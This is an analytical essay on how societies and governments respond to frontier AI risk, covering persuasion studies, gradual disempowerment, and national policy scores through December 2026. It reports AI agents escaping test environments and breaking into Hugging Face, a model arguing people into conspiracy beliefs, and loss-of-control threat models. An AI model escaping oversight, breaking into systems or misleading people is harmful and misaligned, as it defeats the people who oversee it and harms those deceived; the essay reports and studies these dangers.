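A 20% reduction would lower someone's belief from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* notes that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) adds that the reduction was smaller among people whose beliefs were important to their identity. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, summarises later studies, which found that the effect came mainly from the facts in the AI's replies and persisted when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

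The same technique can spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version raised belief almost as much. Participants rated the AI more highly when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

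A second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction gives truth an advantage, but a campaign that wants to mislead people won't use it, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell the difference.

### When institutions stop needing people

AI could also weaken a society's response by making institutions less dependent on people, even if it spreads no falsehoods. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, and partly because the institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for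 labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

If AI replaces most human labour, people lose wages, the power to strike and much of their influence as customers. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't, so each has a reason to hand over more decisions to AI, even if nobody wants the overall result. People could lose influence this way even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none plans a takeover.

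Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries whose governments live on oil revenue. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could respond well to dangers that threatened its revenue and neglect those that threatened only its citizens.

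One institution may fail to correct another. Companies with more money can lobby for weaker rules, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government instead taxes AI profits and gives the money to people without jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

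The process could begin while people still do most of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working without AI will first have to compete with people working with it. If the people working with AI win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, important parts of the economy could drift away from what people want.

### AI inside government

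Both loops operate in government offices. British departments have used frontier AI to find flaws in their own systems, which made them harder to attack. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make administration faster, cheaper and more consistent, with less petty corruption. Such improvements increase governments' capacity to respond, but they are also why governments will want to replace officials with AI.

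Officials who process cases can also question an unlawful order, refuse to carry it out or tell a journalist. Suppose an order needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is about 88%. If AI replaces 18 of them and never objects, the chance falls to 19%. A government could train its AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but if they were all copies of one model and one failed to refuse an order, the rest would fail too.

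A warning from a junior official can fail to reach anyone for the same reason. An AI system that handles hospital reports may spot an outbreak sooner than a person would if somebody has asked it to look, but this helps only if somebody reads what it finds. Governments can get much of the benefit without this risk by using AI to draft, search and test while keeping enough officials to understand the work and object to it.

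### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Many critics think people would keep their influence by owning the AI systems. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader expected shareholders to receive most of the surplus from AI-run companies. The interviewer Robert Wiblin put a similar point to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. The ownership argument is a good reply to the claim that people in general would become poor, but many people own no shares. Ownership also depends on a government that enforces it, and someone with no chance of earning a wage can't recover from losing their savings.

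Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that political leaders and company bosses would be unlikely to lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned. He thinks well-aligned AI might govern better than politicians, who can be selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Since disempowerment would be gradual, people could also study it as it happened and use AI to help them respond.

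Davidson is right that a slow decline gives more warning than a sudden takeover, but the warning helps only if people can still act on it. Voters who notice the decline after their government has stopped needing them may have little leverage left. His argument about leaders can also be true even if everyone else loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the decline early, for example by tracking labour's share of income, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

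Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, above all people's resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and the expectation of powerful AI might likewise cause protests or major conflict before the technology arrives. Some American towns have stopped approving data centres, which gives this some support.

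Kulveit and colleagues fear that expectations can also make people easier to replace, because people will stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. Resistance may not improve the response, since a halt on data centres would do little about escaping agents. Jedlička's objection gives reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but a society in serious conflict over AI might also be worse at dealing with it.

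Kulveit and colleagues' argument also gives some reason for hope. If economic power can buy political influence, political power can also protect people's incomes, so the links between institutions could preserve human influence where it is still strong. This is a reason to settle how to tax and share AI profits while governments still depend on their citizens.

### Who gets the help, and when

The firms that build AI get its help before the regulators who need to keep up with them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and the agency that checks its work has 20, a ratio of 50 to 1. If AI triples the output of the developer's staff and the agency can't use it, the effective ratio becomes 150 to 1, even though the agency is as capable as before. Equal access would keep the ratio at 50 to 1 only if the agency also had the computing power and skilled staff to make equal use of AI.

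Persuasive AI raises the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rich campaigns may get the most capable systems, and that developers could influence a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Cheap access could instead help a small charity compete with a large one, but it would not stop a developer from favouring one side.

Carlsmith expects that any AI system able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do safety research as well as the best human experts. So for a while before such a catastrophe, somebody would probably have a system that could help prevent it. It is less certain that they could trust the system and would use it for that purpose.

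Other hazards need much less advanced AI. Models already on the market out-argued champion debaters, and a campaign can start using one in an afternoon. A public agency may need months to get permission, buy access and train its staff, so it has to start preparing before it knows exactly what it will need the system for.

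## How governments have responded to frontier AI since 2022

Governments have had four years to prepare for more dangerous AI systems since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is fairer to decide what an adequate response requires before looking at what they did, because anyone can make the record look good or bad by choosing which laws or gaps to cite.

### Five tests of an adequate response

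A government that wants to prevent a disaster with frontier AI has to know what companies are building, including models they use only internally. It also needs its own experts to judge how dangerous a model is, because the company that built it has a reason to play the danger down. It needs the legal power to make a company stop, and it has to use that power in time. A model built in one country can do harm in another, so governments also need international agreements, above all between the United States and China.

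The table sets out three levels for each of these abilities.

| Ability | Weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what companies are building | Officials rely on the press and public documents | Developers regularly tell officials some things, by law or by consent | Developers must report powerful models in training and internal use, and officials can inspect them |
| Judge the danger | The state has no testers of its own | State experts test some models, or lack staff, money or a public record | State experts can thoroughly test the leading models |
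| Act by law | Officials have only requests, promises and general laws | A specific law allows fines or orders but leaves out important cases | Officials can stop dangerous training, internal use or release |
| Act fast enough | A response takes years | A response takes months | A response takes weeks or less |
| Coordinate abroad | Governments only talk | Governments share tests, or some of them accept common binding rules | Binding limits, with checks, cover both the United States and China |

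Others might draw these lines elsewhere. The strictest parts, on internal use, reflect the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Rules that take effect at release would not have covered it.

Adding the scores together would be misleading, because a government with excellent testers but no legal power can only ask a company to stop. The five abilities also leave out limiting damage, which depends heavily on hospitals, power companies and others outside AI policy. A government could also have all five abilities and use them badly.

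### From ChatGPT to Bletchley and Seoul

The first reactions came quickly and relied on existing laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI changed how it informed users about their data. China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. In the United States, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July and September.

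On 30 October 2023 Biden went further with an executive order. It legally required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It gave the federal government some information about what companies were building.

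Two days later, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration did not commit them to any limits. A more lasting result was that Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test frontier models.

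At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they set themselves. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American AI safety institute test their models before release, and later that year the American and British institutes tested some models together. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, two governments had experts examining unreleased models, though only with the companies' permission.

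### Reversals in Washington and new laws in the states

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and President Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require the reports regularly but had not finished it, so the duty to report ended.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes kept testing models, but the new names reflected a change of priorities, since the Trump administration was more worried about losing the American lead in AI to China than about the technology's dangers.

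Several American states have passed AI safety laws. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024 but signed a narrower one a year later. That law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and sets rules on incident reports and whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California adopted laws on approving AI auditors in October 2026.

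These laws affect companies well beyond their own states, because a company can't easily write one safety policy for California and another for Texas. But the penalties are small for companies with billions in revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. The federal government could also block the laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects Congress to be much less likely to override the states now that Democrats have won both chambers, so state laws should continue to set the minimum.

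### Europe's new powers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

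The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, only about three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models.

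*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the most alarming events of 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took the broader view that the act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

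Even if the official is right, the act's duties for such a model would begin only after it had escaped. The Commission could then punish a company for an escape but would have little basis for requiring better isolation beforehand. A court may eventually have to decide, and until then each company can argue that its internal tests are outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission also does not yet have full information about AI incidents, and on 6 November it again asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many had happened and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that officials had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what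 their agents were doing, which is a harder problem than secrecy because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed another part of the act, the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These were due to begin mostly in August 2026, but legislators moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay leaves people exposed for longer to unfair or faulty decisions, but it makes little difference to the danger of losing control of a frontier model, which other parts of the act address.

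The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. That day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such apps. The EU can evidently act fast when a harm is easy to see and almost nobody defends it.

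### The White House in 2026

The Trump administration began to change its view of AI in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find serious software flaws. In May, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the strongest model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release.

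A voluntary system can still give officials a lot of influence, since few companies want to offend the president, but without a law that influence is unpredictable. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* criticises how the White House has applied its evaluation system and warns that wide discretion invites arbitrary and unfair decisions. The institute generally opposes regulation, but people who want strict rules have reason to share this worry, because an official who can hold back a safe model as political punishment can also let a dangerous one through as a favour.

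On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of control:

- controls on models during training and use, to keep them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they should not enter;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of the company's board to oversee the other three.

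The accord covers internal models, which is an advantage over laws that apply only after release. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring add that the accord mentions turning these steps into law only as something that may make sense "over time". They also see a legal risk in the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards, because private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under competition law for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

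The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and a committee of its own board receives the findings.

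On 4 October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counted from that date, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force's head, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, has no background in the technology industry (AFP, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*). The Force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

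Officials have described the Force in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its charter leaves industry as the main manager of risk and asks the Force to recommend improvements under existing legal powers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. But Clayton said in October that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force as already telling AI companies to report incidents, though they are not yet legally required to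 do so.

If the Force recommends mandatory reporting, the federal government will be returning to an idea it abandoned in January 2025. Biden's order covered training and test results, while Clayton's proposal concerns incidents. Either would have given officials information they lacked in the spring of 2026.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is also investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which may reveal things the companies would not disclose voluntarily. But consumer law is better suited to cases where a company misled its customers than to cases where it took a risk with an unreleased model.

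The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it aims to coordinate prosecutions, protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and support innovation. The task force will mostly deal with misuse and has little to do with whether developers can control their own models.

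The clearest binding federal rule of autumn 2026 concerned chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres in other countries. On 16 November, about four years after the original restrictions, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this. Other controls had loosened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Chip controls also don't limit what American companies build, and the agents that escaped in 2026 came from American companies.

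### What the new Congress can do

Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models by early December 2026. In September senators had three proposals before them: a requirement for a "kill switch" to shut AI systems down, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their proposal. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for acting before the November elections as "essentially shut".

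Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, 2026; NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). Lau and colleagues put the result at 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump can still veto any bill. He has promised to be "Mr. Veto", though he added that he would probably make deals eventually. The table shows how many Republicans would have to support an AI law if every Democrat did and every member voted.

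| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

It should be possible to find four Republican senators, since several already support AI bills, but finding eleven would be much harder. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, make them liable for harm or set technical standards.

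The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which has supporters in both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its requirements for incident reporting and independent audits. The Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would have been relevant in July, and no current American law gives officials a similar one over internal models.

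The Cato Institute's objection about arbitrary power applies strongly here, because a secretary could use an emergency order against a company whose chatbot displeased the president. The institute proposes a clear threshold and review by a judge, and cites a draft from Anthropic that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Such a threshold is easy to apply after a disaster, but officials acting beforehand must still use judgment to predict whether a model will cross it. Quick court review after the order would limit abuse without making officials wait while AI agents are breaking into other companies.

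The bill's prospects became less certain after the election. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was strengthening it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would let states keep stricter laws and require companies to disclose more about using AI to build better AI. These changes, along with less Republican support, would make the bill easier to veto.

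From January, Democrats in Congress can demand documents and call executives to testify without needing the president's signature. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are now training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. House Democrats have already asked five companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Hearings could therefore give the government more information about frontier AI in 2027 even if no bill passes. Members could also attach modest measures, such as more money for CAISI or tighter chip controls, to the annual spending and defence bills, which are politically difficult for a president to veto.

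### Britain and China

Britain has some of the best government testers of AI but no law on frontier AI. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Its AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' permission to examine their models. A company that expected a bad result could refuse, and the institute could do little except publicize the refusal.

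China has more binding rules. Since 2023, companies have had to register many AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and the government can keep a product off the market without a long court case. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and rules on services that imitate human companions followed in July 2026.

Most of China's AI rules concern what a service tells its users, including whether that content threatens social stability, so a model could pass an assessment under them and still be good at hacking hospital computer systems. Official guidance discusses loss of control but places no binding limits on research. Outsiders also know little about what Chinese officials ask developers in private, so any judgment of China's response is less certain than one of Europe's.

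The United States and China, which build most frontier AI, have occasionally held talks about it. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. It would not limit what either country builds, and neither can verify what happens in the other's data centres.

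### Staff and money

The government bodies that examine AI companies are much smaller than those companies, and their published figures are hard to compare. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI institute, which has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office has reported more than 125 staff, but many of them write guidance or promote the use of AI rather than test models.

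CAISI appears to have the least money. The commentator Thezvi called it a "$15 million pilot program" in May 2026, and thought $84 million would help a lot but still be too little. The $15 million figure is not official. If it is right and each tester costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would employ 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Computing is also expensive, as the failed attempts to make AI break into Google's Chrome showed.

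A small body can still do good work if companies give it access and it concentrates on a few dangers. It will struggle when several developers release models in the same month, or when a test has to run for weeks. Legislators could solve this problem more easily than most others in AI policy, because it mainly takes money, and very little compared with a national budget.

### Scores in December 2026

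The table applies the five tests. Each entry gives the evidence that would change the score.

| Ability | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Partial. Up if a federal law requires reports on training and internal use; down if courts strike down the state laws | Partial. Up if the Commission gets a full list of incidents and internal models; down if a court exempts internal tests | Partial. Up if a law guarantees access; down if a leading developer withdraws | Partial. Up if developers must report internal models; down if registration proves a formality |
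| Judge | Partial. Up if CAISI gets enough money and access to test every leading model; down if it loses staff | Partial. Up if the AI Office publishes thorough tests of its own; down if it relies on companies' results | Strong. Down if the institute misses a serious danger or loses access | Partial. Up if officials publish good tests for dangerous abilities; down if they test only content |
| Act by law | Weak nationally, partial in some states. Up if the FRONTIER Act or a similar law passes | Partial. Up if the Commission stops a dangerous internal use and courts uphold it; down if courts reject its first orders | Weak. Up if Parliament passes a frontier AI law | Partial. Up if binding rules cover dangerous research; down if officials exempt favoured firms |
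| Act fast enough | Partial. Up if officials impose a binding remedy within weeks of an incident; down if the Force's report leads to nothing within a year | Partial. Up if an order follows an incident within weeks; down if the present inquiry takes years | Weak. Up if a bill becomes law within months | Partial. Up if officials act on a dangerous model within weeks; down if rules for such models take years |
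| Coordinate abroad | Partial. Up if it agrees verified limits with China; down if joint testing with allies ends | Partial. Up if its rules become part of a wider treaty; down if members stop applying them | Partial. Up if joint tests lead to binding rules; down if they end | Weak. Up if it accepts shared tests or verified limits |

The speed score covers the whole response to a danger, so Britain's is weak even though its institute tests new models promptly. The American speed score is generous, because the White House reacted within months but mostly by collecting promises. The EU earns a partial score for coordination because its 27 members apply one law, but they include neither of the two countries that lead in building frontier AI.

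No government is strong at acting by law, acting in time or coordinating with other countries. Britain has the only strong score, for judging the danger, but it has no power to act on what its experts find. The EU has that power but a much shorter record of testing. The two could help each other by sharing test results, although companies might then be less willing to show Britain their unreleased models.

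### Fast for a government, slow for AI

Governments responded to AI faster than they had to cars or aircraft, which went decades without national safety rules. World leaders met at Bletchley within a year of ChatGPT's release. The EU's AI Act entered into force 20 months after the release, and the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models after 44 months. Governments also took the unusual step of creating new scientific bodies in peacetime for a danger that had not yet killed large numbers of people.

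This comparison counts new measures but not reversals. A chart of "first rules" would include Biden's 2023 executive order but would not show that it lasted less than 15 months. The comparison also counts a legal power as a response whether or not a government has used it. By December 2026, the EU had asked many questions but was not known to have fined anyone or restricted a frontier model.

The response looks slow compared with the pace of the technology. The Commission asked its questions on 6 November, about four months after agents broke into Hugging Face. Recent estimates based on METR's tests suggest that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. American officials will receive the Force's report almost seven months after the attack, and it will contain recommendations rather than rules.

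The comparison with capability matters more for safety, because a response that is quick by historical standards can still arrive after the harm. No ordinary legislature could meet that standard, but governments can keep up to some extent, and they have been quickest where a body with staff and legal powers already existed. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT within four months of its release, and the AI Office sent its first questions within weeks of gaining its powers. Creating such bodies and giving them enough authority has taken longer.

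### Does policy follow public opinion?

Most Americans seem to want more AI regulation than they have. Wiblin writes that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if these slow development. He also writes that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He names no pollster, but his figures on safety rules closely match a 2025 Gallup survey, in which 80% of Americans and 79% of Republicans wanted such rules. He describes government policy and voters' wishes as "massively out of sync".

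The 2026 election seems to give Wiblin some support, since 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But voters can call many things a major factor. AP reported that voters were mainly frustrated by high prices, the Iran war and corruption, and Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

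Politicians can ignore a large majority if few of its members choose candidates based on the issue. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters favour a safety law and 100 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the law, and 30% of the opponents would because they work in the AI industry or invest in it, a politician who backs the law would gain 16 votes and lose 30. The politician is better off opposing the law, even before counting campaign donations from AI companies.

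Public opinion has had more effect on policy towards data centres, which people can see, than on frontier safety. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of supplying data centres. There was no comparable vote on frontier safety. Ballot measures let voters decide a single issue directly, without weighing it against all the others that matter to them in a congressional election.

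Opinion polls are also too vague to settle what a law should contain. Someone who asks for "safety rules" might want audits, a kill switch or a ban on superintelligence, and politicians can satisfy some of that demand with little effort. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% the new one.

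Policymakers have good reason not to follow every poll, since most people have never had to consider how to test a model or what harm a pause might do. But it is hard to find an expert argument against keeping the government informed through mandatory incident reporting. The idea has support in both parties, Clayton is considering it, and it would not stop any company from building anything. If Congress and the president can't agree even on that by the end of 2027, it will not be for lack of public support.

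## Whether an adequate response should be expected

By December 2026 governments had clearly reacted to frontier AI, but none had strong legal powers to stop dangerous work inside a company. People who argue over whether governments will do better often confuse the claim that societies will react to a danger from AI with the claim that they will react well enough to prevent a catastrophe. If a society has a 95% chance of reacting, and its reaction then has a 40% chance of being adequate, the chance of an adequate response is 38%. Making a reaction certain would raise that chance only to 40%.

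### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His first premise is that people prevented many predicted disasters by acting. His examples are the revolution Marx predicted, various environmental scares and the year-2000 computer problem.

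Readers replied with examples of disasters that people had time to prevent. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others expect. Testing this would require a representative sample of old predictions. Nobody in the discussion had one, so the premise rests on the examples people happen to remember.

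His second premise explains the error. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts, with predictions of what will actually happen. People frightened by a prediction of disaster may prevent it, which would make the prediction false.

Some predictions of this kind can't be accurate, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out. Suppose a disaster is 60% likely if the government does nothing and 5% likely if it acts, and that it acts only when forecasters put the risk at 50% or more. Any forecast of 50% or more makes the government act, which lowers the risk to 5%, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 60%, so no single forecast can be right. Forecasters can avoid the problem by estimating the risk both with and without government action.

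Schubert claims only that people who worry about AI are somewhat too pessimistic if they share this bias, and he allows that they may have already corrected for it. He also warns that optimistic predictions can turn out wrong because people believe them and stop working on the danger.

### Richer societies and the price of safety

A second argument for optimism comes from economics. In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed the idea into a new model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024).

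The argument assumes that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while staying alive matters more. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C to someone whose consumption is C times the level at which life is barely worth living. At C = 2 the year is worth 0.5, and giving up 1% of consumption lowers that value by about 0.005. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of losing the year by at least one percentage point. At C = 10 the year is worth 0.9 and the same sacrifice lowers its value by about 0.001, so a reduction of about 0.11 percentage points is enough.

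The next premise is that money can buy enough safety. In the model's main example, the yearly risk of catastrophe is

k × A × x²

where k is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level instead, x falls to one half and the risk halves. A society that follows the best policy at first accepts rising risk, then gives up more and more consumption until the risk falls. If the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, the risk falls so quickly that the society has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

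In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the risk of catastrophe starts at a present level of 0.1% a year and rises for about 25 years before it falls. Even under the best policy in this simulation, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, partly because the hypothetical planner who chooses the policy gives less weight to later years. A policy can therefore be optimal for the planner and still be inadequate for anyone whose main aim is to avoid catastrophe.

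Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model also assumes governments choose the best policy. If policy is bad enough, faster growth may increase the total risk. In a discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that it treats the world as one decision-maker. Rival countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025) add in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if the values of powerful AI systems become fixed before people recognise the risk, the willingness to pay for safety may come too late.

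Some evidence supports the direction of the effect. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which growing societies increasingly put safety first seem consistent with the data. The amounts are much less encouraging. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh cites estimates by the economist Charles Jones of how much would be worth spending to reduce the existential risk from AI. The main estimate is above 8% of national income a year, even if people care nothing for future generations.

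Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly 0.0001% of its output. They think this is far too low an estimate of the total, because it leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and the cost of regulation. But even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would be only about 0.1% of output.

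The newest version of their paper, from December 2025, concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This concerns technology as a whole, so it doesn't follow that developing AI faster would be safer. AI could advance ahead of the technologies that protect people from it.

### Smallpox and the year 2000

Optimists can also point to dangers that people have overcome, such as smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against it in 1958, and the United States later joined, even though the two countries were threatening each other with nuclear weapons. Within 20 years of the proposal, the disease had stopped spreading naturally. This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a common danger.

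But people took 180 years to eradicate smallpox after Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, and they could keep trying after every failure. The virus also had no animal host, its victims were easy to recognise, and no company made money by spreading it.

The year-2000 problem had a deadline because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion on checks and repairs, and there were few serious failures when the new year came.

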